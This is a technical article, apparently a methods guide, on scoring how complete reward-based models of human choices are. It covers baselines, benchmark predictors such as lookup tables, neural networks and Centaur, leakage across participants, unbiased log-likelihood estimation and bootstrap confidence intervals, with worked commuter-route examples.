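EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores*, a training page for weather forecasters, advises that when a forecast scores below zero, one might as well use the standard forecast. That is sound advice for prediction, but researchers testing whether a reward is right should first refit β. They can also mix the planner's probabilities with the baseline's and fit the mixing weight. The mixture includes the baseline as a special case, so any remaining negative score must come from overfitting or chance.

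### Null models in choice research

Researchers who model choices among a few options face the same decision when they report McFadden's pseudo-R-squared, which is

1 − log-likelihood of the model / log-likelihood of the null model

The null model is the naive baseline. Under log loss, the measure equals (naive error − model error) / naive error. Dividing it by the highest value any rule could reach with the same inputs gives completeness, as with ordinary R-squared, provided both values use the same null model and held-out data.

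*Discrete choice models' ρ2* (Mokhtarian, 2016) identifies the two usual null models, which correspond to the first two baselines in the table above. One makes every option equally likely, and the other predicts each option's overall share of choices. Software packages differ in which they use. The documentation for the statistics package SAS describes McFadden's index with a null model that keeps only an intercept, whereas *gof*, an R function for assessing choice models, uses equal shares by default. It calculates those shares over the options available to each individual, just as the uniform baseline should use only legal actions.

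The choice of baseline can make a large difference to a model's score. TFResource's *Data Assembly and Estimation of Simple Multinomial Logit Models* works through a model of how people in the San Francisco Bay Area traveled to work in 1990. The data cover 5,029 commutes and six modes of travel, and 72% of the commuters drove alone. The log-likelihood is −7,309.6 with equal probabilities, −4,132.9 with overall shares and −3,626.2 with the fitted model. The model's pseudo-R-squared is 0.50 against equal probabilities but only 0.12 against overall shares. The shares alone account for 86% of the model's improvement in log-likelihood over equal probabilities, and travel time, cost and income account for the rest.

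TFResource recommends comparing the model with overall shares when some options are much more popular than others. It also notes that the fitted model is guaranteed to do at least as well as those shares only if it contains a full set of constants for the options. This is the same as requiring the model class to include the baseline. The guarantee applies only to the data used for fitting, so the score on held-out data can still be negative.

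### Reference forecasts in meteorology

Weather forecasters report skill scores, which divide a forecast's improvement over a reference forecast by the improvement a perfect forecast would achieve. CAWCR's *Forecast Verification* lists random chance, persistence and climatology as typical references. Persistence predicts no change, like a baseline that repeats the last action, and climatology uses long-run frequencies, like the action-frequency baseline.

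A perfect forecast in this formula predicts the outcome with certainty. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, objects that uncertainty about the current state of the atmosphere makes such a forecast impossible. He considers replacing it with the best achievable probabilistic forecast, which would give the formula for completeness, but argues that we can't expect to know how good that forecast would be. This second objection is stronger for long trajectories than for laboratory choices, where lookup tables work well.

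Forecasters have generally favored a stronger reference than the "worst case" of Fudenberg and colleagues. In *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, Murphy (1992) reports general agreement that the reference should be the most accurate naive method. In *The impact of using persistence as a reference on forecast skill*, Mittermaier (2007) calls persistence a "sterner test" than a random forecast. *Assessing the Skill of Yes/No Forecasts for Markov Observations*, by Briggs and Ruppert, shows that the best naive prediction depends on both the loss and how common the event is. Likewise, a baseline built from action frequencies should predict the frequencies themselves under log loss, but always choose the most common action under accuracy.

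A baseline can also be too weak because it pools situations that everyone knows to be different. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagined a planet with two islands where nobody can forecast the weather beyond each island's long-run frequencies. If the temperature is above zero on 84% of days on one island and 16% on the other, forecasting those two frequencies gives a skill score of 0.46 against a pooled baseline that always forecasts 50%. The score should be zero, because the forecasts use only the known climate. Hamill and Juras recommend analyzing each climate separately.

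Similarly, a driving model could score well against pooled action frequencies just by distinguishing motorways from city streets. If researchers think that difference is too obvious to deserve credit, they can give the baseline separate frequencies for each road type. But if they keep subdividing, the baseline eventually becomes a lookup table with separate frequencies for every state. With enough data, its error approaches the irreducible error for predictions from the state alone. The achievable gain then shrinks towards zero, and small errors in estimating it cause large errors in the completeness score. This is the main argument against always using the strongest available baseline.

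### Which baselines to report

No single baseline suits every study. *How do I know if my forecasts are better?* compared 23 ways of deriving benchmarks for river forecasts and found that the calculated skill could depend on which benchmark was used. With that many options, researchers who choose a baseline after seeing the results can usually find one that makes their model look good.

Researchers should therefore name one principal baseline in advance and also report the score under at least one stronger baseline. The principal baseline should fit their claim. Uniform choice over legal actions suits a claim that the model predicts behavior at all, while a claim that people care about more than distance needs a shortest-path baseline. Researchers should compare held-out errors to confirm that the second baseline is stronger, since a more elaborate rule such as the zero-reward planner can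 predict worse than uniform guessing. They should also publish the errors of the baselines, the model and the benchmark, so that readers can calculate completeness using whichever baseline they prefer.

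## Building the machine-learning benchmark and testing that it is good enough

The irreducible error is the only term in the completeness formula that researchers can't measure directly. They estimate it with a benchmark predictor, so they need evidence that the predictor's error is close to the irreducible error.

### Lookup tables for repeated situations

When people face the same situations many times, the simplest good benchmark is a lookup table. For each situation, it stores the average answer for squared error, the action frequencies for log loss, or the most common action for accuracy. The table makes no assumptions about how situations are related, so its error approaches the irreducible error as data accumulate. With limited data, sampling noise in the entries raises the expected error. An entry based on n observations adds about σ²/n under squared error, where σ² is the variance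 of people's answers in that situation, and about (K − 1)/(2n) nats under log loss, where K is the number of available actions.

Fudenberg and colleagues had an average of from 50 observations per situation for the games to 179 for the lotteries. To check whether this was enough, they compared the table with bagged decision trees, which fit trees to many random resamples of the data and combine their predictions. Trees pool similar situations, so they work better than a table when data are scarce. If the trees had predicted better, it would have meant that the table had too little data. They also recomputed the table's error on random subsamples of the data.

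| Application | Bagged trees | Table, 10% of data | Table, 70% of data | Table, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotteries | 65.65 | 69.47 | 65.68 | 65.58 |
| Games, set A | 0.45 | 0.419 | 0.413 | 0.410 |
| Games, set B | 0.36 | 0.347 | 0.344 | 0.340 |
| Games, set C | 0.29 | 0.273 | 0.268 | 0.267 |
| Random sequences | 0.2442 | 0.2592 | 0.2448 | 0.2441 |

The trees never beat the table, and the table's error with 70% of the data was close to its error with all the data. Fudenberg and colleagues concluded that more data would barely improve the predictions. This is convincing for the lotteries and games but less so for the coin flips, because the change in error should be judged relative to the achievable gain. Using all the data instead of 70% lowers the error by 0.3% of the achievable gain for the lotteries and by 12% for the coin flips, where the drop is 0.0007.

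The σ²/n formula gives a rough correction. With about 150 training strings per opening, sampling noise adds 0.0016 to the table's error, which puts the irreducible error near 0.2425. Rabin and Vayanos's theory would then be about 11% complete instead of 14%. The same correction lowers prospect theory's score by only about one percentage point. With a tenth of the coin-flip data, the table's error is higher than a naive guess's 0.25, so the table couldn't serve as a benchmark.

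A table can also pick up quirks of one experiment. Kleinberg and colleagues found that 57% of the strings began with heads, a preference that neither theory allows for. They therefore applied the table to strings made of other symbols and to flips at other positions. The theories still achieved no more than 20% of the table's improvement over guessing, so the table's advantage did not come only from habits specific to the original task.

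### Networks for states that occur once

For states that occur only once, the benchmark is usually a neural network trained by behavior cloning, which can generalize from similar states.

The choice of algorithm can greatly affect the benchmark. Kleinberg and colleagues gave two standard algorithms the same 55 features of the coin-flip openings, such as the number of heads and the length of the last run. A decision tree achieved 93% of the lookup table's improvement, while lasso regression, a linear method that penalizes large weights, achieved only 41%. Rabin and Vayanos's theory would be 14% complete measured against the tree and 32% complete measured against the lasso. Without a lookup table, researchers who tried only the lasso would not have known how much it missed. They should try several kinds of model and keep the one with the lowest error on validation data, which is separate from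 the training and test data. If they chose by test error, they would partly be selecting for luck on the test data, and the chosen model's test error would understate its error on new data.

The network must also be able to use all the permitted inputs. A feedforward network is enough if the only input is the current state, while a history of past actions calls for a recurrent network or a transformer. A transformer can read only a limited amount of text at once. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) fine-tuned fourteen language models on Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices from 160 psychology experiments written out as text. One of their models had a limit of 4,096 tokens (word fragments) and lost 40% of the trials because many transcripts were longer.

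Regularization keeps a network from memorizing its training data. Common methods are weight decay, which penalizes large parameters, and early stopping, which keeps the version of the network with the lowest validation error. Too little regularization lets the benchmark fit noise, and too much makes it miss real patterns. Both raise its error on held-out data, so researchers should tune the regularization strength on the validation data.

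Learning curves show whether a benchmark is still improving. Researchers train it on, for example, an eighth, a quarter, half and all of the data and plot the held-out error, then repeat this with networks of different sizes, as others have done with moves in the board game four-in-a-row. In Oh and Gobet's largest model, with 14 billion parameters, four successive doublings of the data lowered the log loss by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008 nats. They concluded that more participants of the same kind would add little. If the gains kept shrinking by about a fifth per doubling, unlimited data would lower the loss by roughly another 0.03 nats. That would be 3% of the achievable gain if the achievable gain were 1 nat, and 30% if it were 0.1 nats.

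A benchmark's error can level off above the irreducible error. Eight of Oh and Gobet's models, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, had log losses between 0.509 and 0.537 on held-out people. This may be close to the irreducible error, but all eight are transformers trained in the same way on the same data, and Oh and Gobet acknowledge that the training method may be unable to extract some of the structure. The evidence would be stronger if a very different kind of model leveled off at the same error.

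Calibration matters too, because a network can rank actions correctly and still give poor probabilities. Suppose drivers turn right at a junction 80% of the time and the network predicts a right turn with probability 95%. Its log loss is 0.64, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss and an irreducible loss of 0.50. A reward model that predicts a right turn with probability 70% is 87% complete relative to the irreducible loss, but would appear about 315% complete if this network were the benchmark. The usual correction, temperature scaling, divides the network's log scores by a constant fitted on validation data. Here, a constant of 2.1 lowers the predicted probability from 95% to 80%. One constant may not correct the probabilities in every kind of state, so researchers should also group predictions by probability and check that people took the action about as often as predicted.

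A benchmark can also be tested on simulated behavior, where the true choice probabilities are known. Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, simulated people choosing repeatedly among four options whose rewards drifted over time. In one condition, the choices depended only on learned rewards, apart from some random errors. A language model fine-tuned on 1,000 simulated people had a log loss of 0.392 on new ones. The true policy's loss was 0.356 and uniform guessing's was 1.386, so the model achieved about 97% of the possible improvement over guessing. The model was not given each simulated person's learning rate, which the true policy used.

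Researchers can run the same test with a reward model. They use its planner to simulate as many trajectories as they have real ones, train the benchmark on them, and compare the benchmark's error with the planner's. If the benchmark can't learn the planner's behavior from that much data, it has probably missed patterns in real behavior too. Passing the test is weaker evidence that the benchmark is good enough, since people may be harder to predict than the simulation.

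### Why a weak benchmark gives an upper bound

Let N be the naive error, M the reward model's error, I the irreducible error and B the benchmark's error. Researchers want (N − M)/(N − I) but measure (N − M)/(N − B). The two are related by

measured completeness = true completeness × (N − I)/(N − B)

The last factor is 1 divided by the benchmark's completeness. No prediction rule can have an expected error below I, so B is at least I. The factor is therefore at least 1 as long as the benchmark beats the naive baseline. If the reward model also beats the baseline, its measured completeness is equal to or higher than its true completeness. If the reward model does worse than the baseline, both scores are negative and the measured one is equal or lower.

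When Kleinberg and colleagues used their two-split decision tree instead of the lookup table as the benchmark, the score of Rabin and Vayanos's theory rose from 13% to 35%, which is roughly 13% divided by the tree's own completeness of 0.38.

A low score is therefore more informative than a high one. If a reward model scores 14% against an imperfect benchmark, its true completeness is at most 14%. If it scores 80%, its true completeness could be 80%, or 72% if the benchmark captures 90% of the achievable gain, or 40% if it captures half.

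The bound applies to expected errors, so errors measured on test data can violate it by chance. The bound also applies to the reward model as fitted. If researchers fitted the reward badly, other parameter values might predict better, and the model class could be more complete than its score.

### Scores above 100%

When the reward model predicts better than the benchmark, its score exceeds 100%. Unless this is due to chance, the benchmark fails to capture some predictable behavior. The score then doesn't show how complete the reward model is, because the amount of predictable behavior it still misses is unknown. Rounding the score down to 100% doesn't justify calling the model complete. Using the reward model as the new benchmark doesn't help either, since it would score exactly 100% however much it missed.

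If the learning curve is still falling, the simplest remedy is to collect more data. A network usually benefits more from extra data than a reward model with a few parameters does.

Another remedy is an ensemble, which averages the probabilities from several networks. Its log loss can't be higher than the average of its members' losses. Suppose two networks assigned probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 to the action a person took. Their losses average 0.65, while the averaged probability of 0.6 has a loss of 0.51. The ensemble may still be worse than its best member, so researchers should compare the two on validation data.

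Researchers can also build the theory into the benchmark. In 2019, Bourgin and colleagues first trained networks on choices generated by a cognitive model and then on human choices. The same year, Plonsky and colleagues gave machine-learning models the predictions of behavioral theories as inputs. For a reward model, the benchmark can learn a correction to the planner's predictions:

log b(a | s) = log q(a | s) + g(s, a) − log Z(s)

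Here q is the planner's probability, g is the network's correction, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. If g starts at zero, training begins from the planner's predictions. Researchers can keep that starting point unless a later version does better on validation data, so the benchmark should rarely end up much worse than the planner. The benchmark is no longer purely a direct behavior model, but the completeness formula only requires it to predict with low error from the same inputs.

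With this kind of benchmark, the score can move towards 100% only because the network did not learn a useful correction. Such a score is more convincing if a separately trained network has a similar error.

### Centaur and other pretrained models

Many studies have too few participants to train a good network from scratch, but they could use a model already trained on other experiments. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known example, Centaur. Binz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model, on Psych-101, a dataset of transcripts covering more than 60,000 people. Each transcript contains one person's whole session, and training counted only errors in predicting that person's responses. They trained only small added components, called adapters, and left the base model unchanged. They made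 a single pass through the data because longer training led to overfitting.

Centaur was trained on data from 90% of the participants in each Psych-101 experiment and tested on the rest. It was also tested on experiments outside Psych-101: a two-step decision task with a new cover story, a three-option version of a familiar two-option reward task, and a test of logical reasoning.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Cognitive models |
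|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | no suitable model |

With Centaur as the benchmark and uniform guessing as the baseline, the cognitive model would be about 45% complete on the task with the new cover story and 17% complete on the three-option task. These scores partly reflect how Binz and colleagues set up the comparison. They gave each cognitive model one set of parameters for everybody, and on new experiments they took those parameters from the most similar experiment in the training data, while Centaur could adjust to each person by reading that person's earlier choices. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that this puts traditional models at a disadvantage, because researchers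 usually fit them to individuals.

Several critics deny that Centaur is a model of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes it as a step towards a model of behavior without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that similar behavior doesn't establish similar processing. According to *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026), Centaur completes stories about experiments rather than taking part in them. These objections count against using Centaur as a theory of the mind but not as a benchmark, which has to predict behavior accurately but doesn't have to explain it.

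Namazova and colleagues raise the more practical objection that Centaur predicts people's next choices well but simulates people badly. They ran it on a task in which the better of two options becomes the worse one halfway through, and fed its own choices back to it. In some runs, it never switched to the option that had become better. Binz and colleagues had reported humanlike simulations in three other experiments. In one of these, where people explore more when they have more choices left, Centaur's average reward was close to people's. But when Namazova and colleagues examined how often it chose the better option in that task, they did not find the human pattern. Poor simulation is a problem for researchers who want to replace participants or score whole generated trajectories, but it matters less for a score based on next-action log loss, because the benchmark always receives the person's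 real history.

Centaur's results on unfamiliar tasks are a bigger problem for using it as a benchmark. Namazova and colleagues tested it on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people must discover a sorting rule that changes without warning. Psych-101 doesn't include this test, and a model designed for the test predicted people's choices better than Centaur did. That model would score above 100%. The cognitive model would also score above 100% in the one Psych-101 experiment where Binz and colleagues found that Centaur did not outperform it.

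In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) collected new data from 591 people on twelve tasks in four categories. Averaged over three training runs, Centaur predicted held-out people better than Qwen3-14B, a general language model not fine-tuned on behavior, on tasks that involved learning from rewards (log loss of 0.86 against 0.92, where lower is better). Qwen3-14B was slightly better in the other three categories. For example, its log loss on choices involving risk or delay was 1.03, and Centaur's was 1.07.

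Oh and Gobet's small models have the same limitation. On held-out people from Psych-101, several matched the log loss of 0.524 that Oh and Gobet got from their reproduction of Centaur. (They averaged over tasks, so this figure isn't comparable with the 0.44 above.) A model with 0.6 billion parameters could match it if its adapters were large enough. But on 18 experiments outside Psych-101, the eight models that had similar losses on Psych-101 ranged from 0.788 to 1.033. Only three of the fourteen models beat the 0.869 of Qwen3-14B without fine-tuning. Oh and Gobet conclude that such models can estimate the limit of prediction for the kinds of experiment in their training data, but that nobody has validated them beyond that. Researchers modeling drivers or chess players would still need to train their own benchmark.

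Another dispute concerns the information these models use. Oh and Gobet describe two 2025 studies, by Xie and Zhu and by Liu and Ding, which found that most of Centaur's accuracy survived when its input contained only past choices or lacked the task instructions. Each study covered four experiments. Oh and Gobet tested eight of their own models on 27 experiments and measured how much of the improvement over uniform guessing remained:

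| Input to the model | Improvement retained |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| No instructions | 84% |
| Placeholders instead of stimuli and feedback | −12% |
| Past choices with minimal instructions | −26% |

The negative figures mean that the models predicted worse than chance, so they had relied on what participants saw and were told. The test doesn't show how much past choices could predict on their own, because Oh and Gobet didn't retrain the models on the reduced inputs, and a network may fail just because the format is unfamiliar. In Xie's simulation, choices depended on rewards, but a language model trained without any information about rewards still captured 88% of the achievable gain, with a log loss of 0.475. Past choices can evidently substitute for much of the missing information.

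Xie also replaced each simulated person's rewards with somebody else's while leaving the past choices unchanged. This raised log loss by 2.07 nats for the true policy but by only 0.19 for the language model trained with rewards. An accurate network can therefore rely on different inputs than the people it predicts do. That is acceptable in a benchmark as long as the reward model also has access to those inputs, but researchers shouldn't infer what people care about from the inputs the benchmark relies on.

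### Keeping test people out of the training data

A weak benchmark inflates measured completeness, but having the same people in the training and test data can lower it. A benchmark that has learned those people's habits can have an error below the irreducible error for new people. Suppose the naive error is 0.69, the reward model's error is 0.55, and the irreducible error for a new driver is 0.50. The reward model's true completeness is 74%. A network that has memorized regular commuters' routes might have an error of 0.40, which would reduce the measured score to 48%. The same leak would hardly help a reward model with a dozen weights, because it can't memorize individual routes.

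If the score is meant to describe new people, all of a person's trajectories belong in the same set (training, validation or test). This applies to every step that uses behavioral data, including pretraining, early stopping and temperature scaling. The benchmark can still use a test person's earlier actions to predict the next one, provided the reward model can too. Namazova and colleagues cleared the model's input before each new participant so that one person's choices couldn't affect predictions for the next.

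Leakage is harder to rule out with a pretrained benchmark. Researchers who use Centaur on an experiment from Psych-101 should score it only on the 10% of participants whom Binz and colleagues held out. Even then, some of Psych-101 may have been in the text Meta originally trained Llama on, because the data are publicly available.

The same person may also be in the training data for one experiment and the test data for another. Asano and colleagues note that Psych-101 doesn't link people across tasks, so this overlap could go unnoticed. Behavior in one task carries some information about behavior in another. Asano and colleagues trained a model to predict a person's choices from that person's behavior in a different task, and its advantage depended on receiving the right person's behavior. But Centaur has no identifier connecting a person's sessions, so the overlap probably has little effect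 on its error. Researchers can avoid both problems by testing on new participants whose data they collected after the benchmark's training ended.

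## Computing the score and its uncertainty

Once researchers have chosen the task, inputs, error measure, baseline and benchmark, they can compute completeness from three average errors with a single division. It is harder to score planners whose probabilities can't be calculated, and to estimate how much the score would change with a different sample of people.

### The procedure with a worked example

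1. Divide the data into training, validation and test sets, by person if the score is meant to describe new people.
2. Fit the reward weights and the planner's parameters, such as β and the error rate, on the training set.
3. Train the benchmark on the same training set with the same inputs, using the validation set to choose its size and stopping point.
4. For every action in the test set, record who acted and the losses of the naive baseline, the reward model and the benchmark.
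5. Average each of the three losses over the test set and put the averages into the completeness formula.

Suppose commuters choose among three routes with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on dry days and 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 on wet days, and the two kinds of day are equally common. Researchers fit a Boltzmann-rational planner whose reward has one constant per route and ignores the weather. The best-fitting constants, multiplied by β, are 1.39, 1.61 and 0. Their exponentials are 4, 5 and 1, so the planner predicts probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 every day. A benchmark with plenty of data learns the true probabilities for each kind of day.

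| Day and route | Share of choices | Uniform loss | Model loss | Optimal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, route 1 | 30% | 1.099 | 0.916 | 0.511 |
| Dry, route 2 | 15% | 1.099 | 0.693 | 1.204 |
| Dry, route 3 | 5% | 1.099 | 2.303 | 2.303 |
| Wet, route 1 | 10% | 1.099 | 0.916 | 1.609 |
| Wet, route 2 | 35% | 1.099 | 0.693 | 0.357 |
| Wet, route 3 | 5% | 1.099 | 2.303 | 2.303 |
| Average | | 1.099 | 0.943 | 0.850 |

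With the averages taken to four decimal places, completeness is (1.0986 − 0.9433)/(1.0986 − 0.8499) = 0.1553/0.2487, or 62%. The three-decimal averages would give 63%, a rounding error that researchers can avoid by rounding only at the end. The missing 38% is entirely due to the weather, so a reward with separate constants for dry and wet days would be fully complete.

The same predictions can get very different scores if the researchers change another part of the comparison:

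| Change | Naive error | Model error | Benchmark error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.099 | 0.943 | 0.850 | 62% |
| Overall route frequencies as baseline | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.850 | 0% |
| Undertrained benchmark | 1.099 | 0.943 | 0.880 | 71% |
| Benchmark without weather as an input | 1.099 | 0.943 | 0.943 | 100% |
| Share of wrong predictions | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.350 | 53% |
| Brier score | 0.667 | 0.580 | 0.500 | 52% |

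The model predicts exactly the overall route frequencies, so it can't improve on them. No prediction made without knowing the weather can do better, which makes the model complete when the benchmark leaves out the weather. When only the top choice counts, the model always picks route 2 and is right half the time, while the best rule switches to route 1 on dry days and is right 65% of the time.

Researchers should average the errors before dividing. The model is 55% complete on dry days and 67% complete on wet days, and averaging those scores gives 61% instead of the correct 62%. Averaging scores across people can be much less accurate. If someone picks routes almost at random, the achievable gain is near zero, and dividing by it can produce a score of several hundred percent, positive or negative. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, proves that a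 single ratio of totals gives such cases almost no weight, for any loss that adds up over observations. In cross-validation, where each part of the data (a fold) serves as the test set in turn, researchers should likewise average each error over the folds and form one ratio.

Much of a model's score can come from fitting its parameters to the experiment it is scored on. Einsiedler also scored theories of risky choice without fitting them, by drawing their parameters from the range that earlier studies had found. On lotteries over gains, prospect theory kept 66% of the completeness it had when fitted. Researchers who take a reward from earlier work can skip step 2, but their score isn't directly comparable with a fitted model's.

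### When researchers can only simulate the planner

The three-route planner gives its probabilities directly. A planner that searches a game tree with random noise produces only one move per run, and calculating the probability of each move may be impossible. If so, researchers have to estimate the log loss from repeated runs.

The obvious way to estimate the log loss is to run the planner a fixed number of times from the state the person faced and count how often it chooses the person's action. If it never does, the estimated loss is infinite. Adding one to both counts, which estimates the probability as (matches + 1)/(runs + 1), keeps the loss finite. But van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma (2020) show in *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling* that the estimate is still biased, as it is for any method with a fixed number of runs.

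The bias can be large enough to make a score meaningless. With ten runs per choice, the average estimated loss for route 3 is 1.82, while the true loss is 2.30. Across all choices, the model's estimated loss averages 0.842, which is below the irreducible error, so its estimated completeness is 103%. With 100 runs, the estimate is 66%, still four points too high. Collecting more test data wouldn't help, because the bias per action stays the same.

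Inverse binomial sampling removes the bias by letting the number of runs vary. For each action in the test set, researchers run the planner until it chooses the action the person took. If this takes K runs, the estimated loss is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(K − 1)

or zero if the first run matches. The term 1/k enters the sum only if the first k runs all miss. If p is the planner's probability for the action, that happens with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The expected estimate is therefore Σ (1 − p)ᵏ/k, which equals −log p, the true loss.

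An action with probability p takes 1/p runs on average. In the example, that is 2.5 runs for route 1, 2 for route 2 and 10 for route 3, or 3 per choice overall. The method therefore uses more runs for actions the planner is less likely to produce, which is where a fixed number of runs does worst. If the planner never produces some action, the sampling never stops. Adding a small error rate to the planner's choices prevents this, and van Opheusden and colleagues also describe a threshold for stopping early.

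The estimates are noisy, but their variance for one action never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. In the three-route example with 2,000 test choices, one pass of the method adds a standard error of 7.6 percentage points to completeness. Averaging 100 passes reduces that to 0.8 points.

The method needs discrete actions and a planner that can start from any recorded state and history. Some planners can generate a whole trajectory but can't easily produce the next action after a given sequence of past ones. Researchers should also match actions one at a time. If a planner gives each of 20 recorded actions a probability of 0.5, reproducing the whole trajectory takes about a million attempts on average, while matching each action separately takes about 40 single-step runs in total.

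Biased likelihoods also distort the fitted parameters. Van Opheusden and colleagues simulated people judging which way a pattern was tilted, then tried to recover the parameters they had used. With fewer than 20 runs per trial, the fixed method gave a strongly biased estimate of perceptual noise, and even 100 runs weren't enough to estimate accurately how often people guessed at random. Inverse binomial sampling estimated both reasonably well with far fewer runs. The lowest loss found during fitting is partly due to luck, so van Opheusden and colleagues recommend re-estimating the loss at the chosen parameters.

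In *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023) applied the method to 10.9 million games of four-in-a-row. They used 90% for training and 5% each for validation and testing. Running the planner on all the training moves at every fitting step would have been too slow, so they estimated the loss for each parameter setting from 100,000 moves. They repeated the fitting 20 times, kept the best parameters, and averaged 100 estimates for each test move.

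### Resampling people

Completeness is a ratio of two differences between losses measured on the same test actions, so the errors in those losses are related. The bootstrap accounts for this without a special formula. Suppose the test set has 100 commuters with 20 choices each. Researchers draw 100 commuters at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They take all the choices of the people drawn, with all three losses for each choice, and compute completeness. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the confidence interval. Einsiedler also resamples people 1,000 times and assigns all of a person's answers to the same fold.

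Keeping the three losses together matters because surprising actions produce high losses for both the model and the benchmark. A choice of route 3, for example, gives each a loss of 2.303. With 2,000 independent choices, the gap of 0.093 between the model and the optimum has a standard error of 0.009. Treating the two errors as coming from separate samples would double that standard error to 0.018.

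Resampling single choices would be correct only if the choices were independent, but people's habits make their own choices correlated. For independent choices, the standard error of the 62% score is 2.7 points, which gives an interval of 57% to 68%. If each person makes m choices, and the contributions of those choices to the score's error have correlation ρ within a person, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With 20 choices per person and a correlation of 0.1, it rises to 4.6 points and the interval widens to 53% to 71%. If players affect each other's choices, as in repeated games, researchers should resample whole groups.

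With very large datasets, these corrections may hardly matter. Kuperwajs and colleagues report an average gap of 0.29993 nats per move between their planner and their best network, with a standard error of 0.00039. Each game has about eight recorded moves, so even if the gap were identical for every move in a game, the standard error would rise only to about 0.001.

This bootstrap keeps the fitted models fixed, so it leaves out the uncertainty from the training data. To include it, researchers have to refit the model and benchmark on resampled training data, or at least repeat the whole procedure with several random splits and starting points. If they combine resampling with cross-validation, they must put all copies of a person's data in the same fold. Otherwise, the benchmark can be trained on one copy and tested on another.

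A formula can replace the bootstrap when observations are independent. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang take the difference between the model's and the benchmark's losses on each observation, calculate the standard deviation of these differences, and divide it by the achievable gain and the square root of the number of observations. The estimator printed above their formula is one minus completeness, but both have the same standard error. On lotteries over gains, a three-parameter version of prospect theory scored 95% with a standard error of 1 point, and a version with only a curved value function scored 18% with a standard error of 8 points. On losses, the corresponding one-parameter version scored 9% with a standard error of 8 points, so it may be no better than the naive baseline.

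Those standard errors are probably too small. The formula treats answers as independent, although each person valued about 25 lotteries of each kind. It also treats the achievable gain as known exactly, which matters little for nearly complete models but more for others. This second assumption can make the standard error too large or too small. In the three-route example, the formula gives a standard error of 3.7 points, but including the uncertainty in the achievable gain reduces it to 2.7.

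### When the achievable gain is small

Suppose each route probability were only a tenth as far from one-third as before. People would then choose the routes with probabilities 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31 on dry days and 0.32, 0.37 and 0.31 on wet days. A planner that predicts the overall frequencies would be 53% complete, but the achievable gain would be only 0.0025. With 2,000 independent choices, the score would have a standard error of 31 points. Reducing the standard error to the earlier 2.7 points would take about 270,000 choices.

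The achievable gain has a standard error of 0.0016 in this case, so we can't rule out that the choices are completely unpredictable. In some bootstrap samples, the achievable gain will be near zero or negative, so the score will be huge or have the wrong sign.

Fieller's method, a standard way to construct an interval for a ratio, avoids the division. For a candidate score k, researchers compute the following quantity for each action and add it up for each person:

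(naive loss − model loss) − k × (naive loss − benchmark loss)

If k is the true completeness, the expected total is zero. The confidence interval contains every k for which the average total across people does not differ significantly from zero. When the achievable gain isn't clearly positive, the interval is infinitely wide. Researchers should then report the two differences with their standard errors instead of the ratio.

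Small gains also make scores sensitive to which data researchers keep. In the coin-flip study, where the achievable gain was tiny, Fudenberg and colleagues repeated the analysis with the first 25 strings from every worker, including workers they had previously excluded. The error of Rabin and Vayanos's theory barely changed, but the benchmark's error fell from 0.2441 to 0.2326, and the theory's completeness fell from 14% to 5%.

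### Why fold-based standard errors are heuristic

Fudenberg and colleagues give a standard error for most of the prediction errors in their 2022 study, using a method they call "heuristic (but popular)". They compute the test error in each of ten folds and report the standard deviation of those ten numbers, which measures how much the error varies between folds. The standard error of the average would be about a third as large if the folds were independent.

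However, the folds aren't independent. Any two of the ten training sets share eight-ninths of their data, so the models fitted to them make similar mistakes. The random split also spreads each person's answers across many folds. Because the folds contain mostly the same people, comparing them doesn't show how much the error would change with new participants.

The method's biggest limitation for completeness is that it treats each error separately. A fold with unusual answers raises both errors, so the gap between them varies much less than their separate standard errors suggest. On the lottery data, the standard errors are 4.18 for prospect theory's error and 3.00 for the lookup table's, which could make the gap of 2.85 look like noise. On the gains alone, the paired formula of Fudenberg, Gao and Liang implies a standard error of about 0.4 for a gap of 1.88.

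### What to report

Readers need the errors behind a score in order to check it. When Fudenberg, Gao and Liang divided the lottery participants into three groups, they reported that prospect theory was 98%, 88% and 92% complete. The average errors in the same table give 89%, 93% and 92%. A report of completeness should state:

- the prediction task, the inputs, the error measure and the mix of situations;
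- the unit held out (actions, trajectories, people or environments) and the number of people and actions in each set;
- the form of the reward and the planner, and which parameters the researchers fitted, including any error rate;
- the naive baseline, and the score under at least one stronger baseline;
- the type of benchmark, how the researchers tuned it, and the evidence that its error is close to the irreducible error;
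- the naive, model and benchmark errors on the same test actions, with enough decimal places to recalculate the score;
- the completeness score with its confidence interval, the unit of resampling, and whether the interval includes uncertainty from training;
- the achievable gain with its own confidence interval;
- for simulated planners, the method of estimating the log loss and the number of repetitions.

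## Scores when the goal is known: board games and a cooperative cooking game

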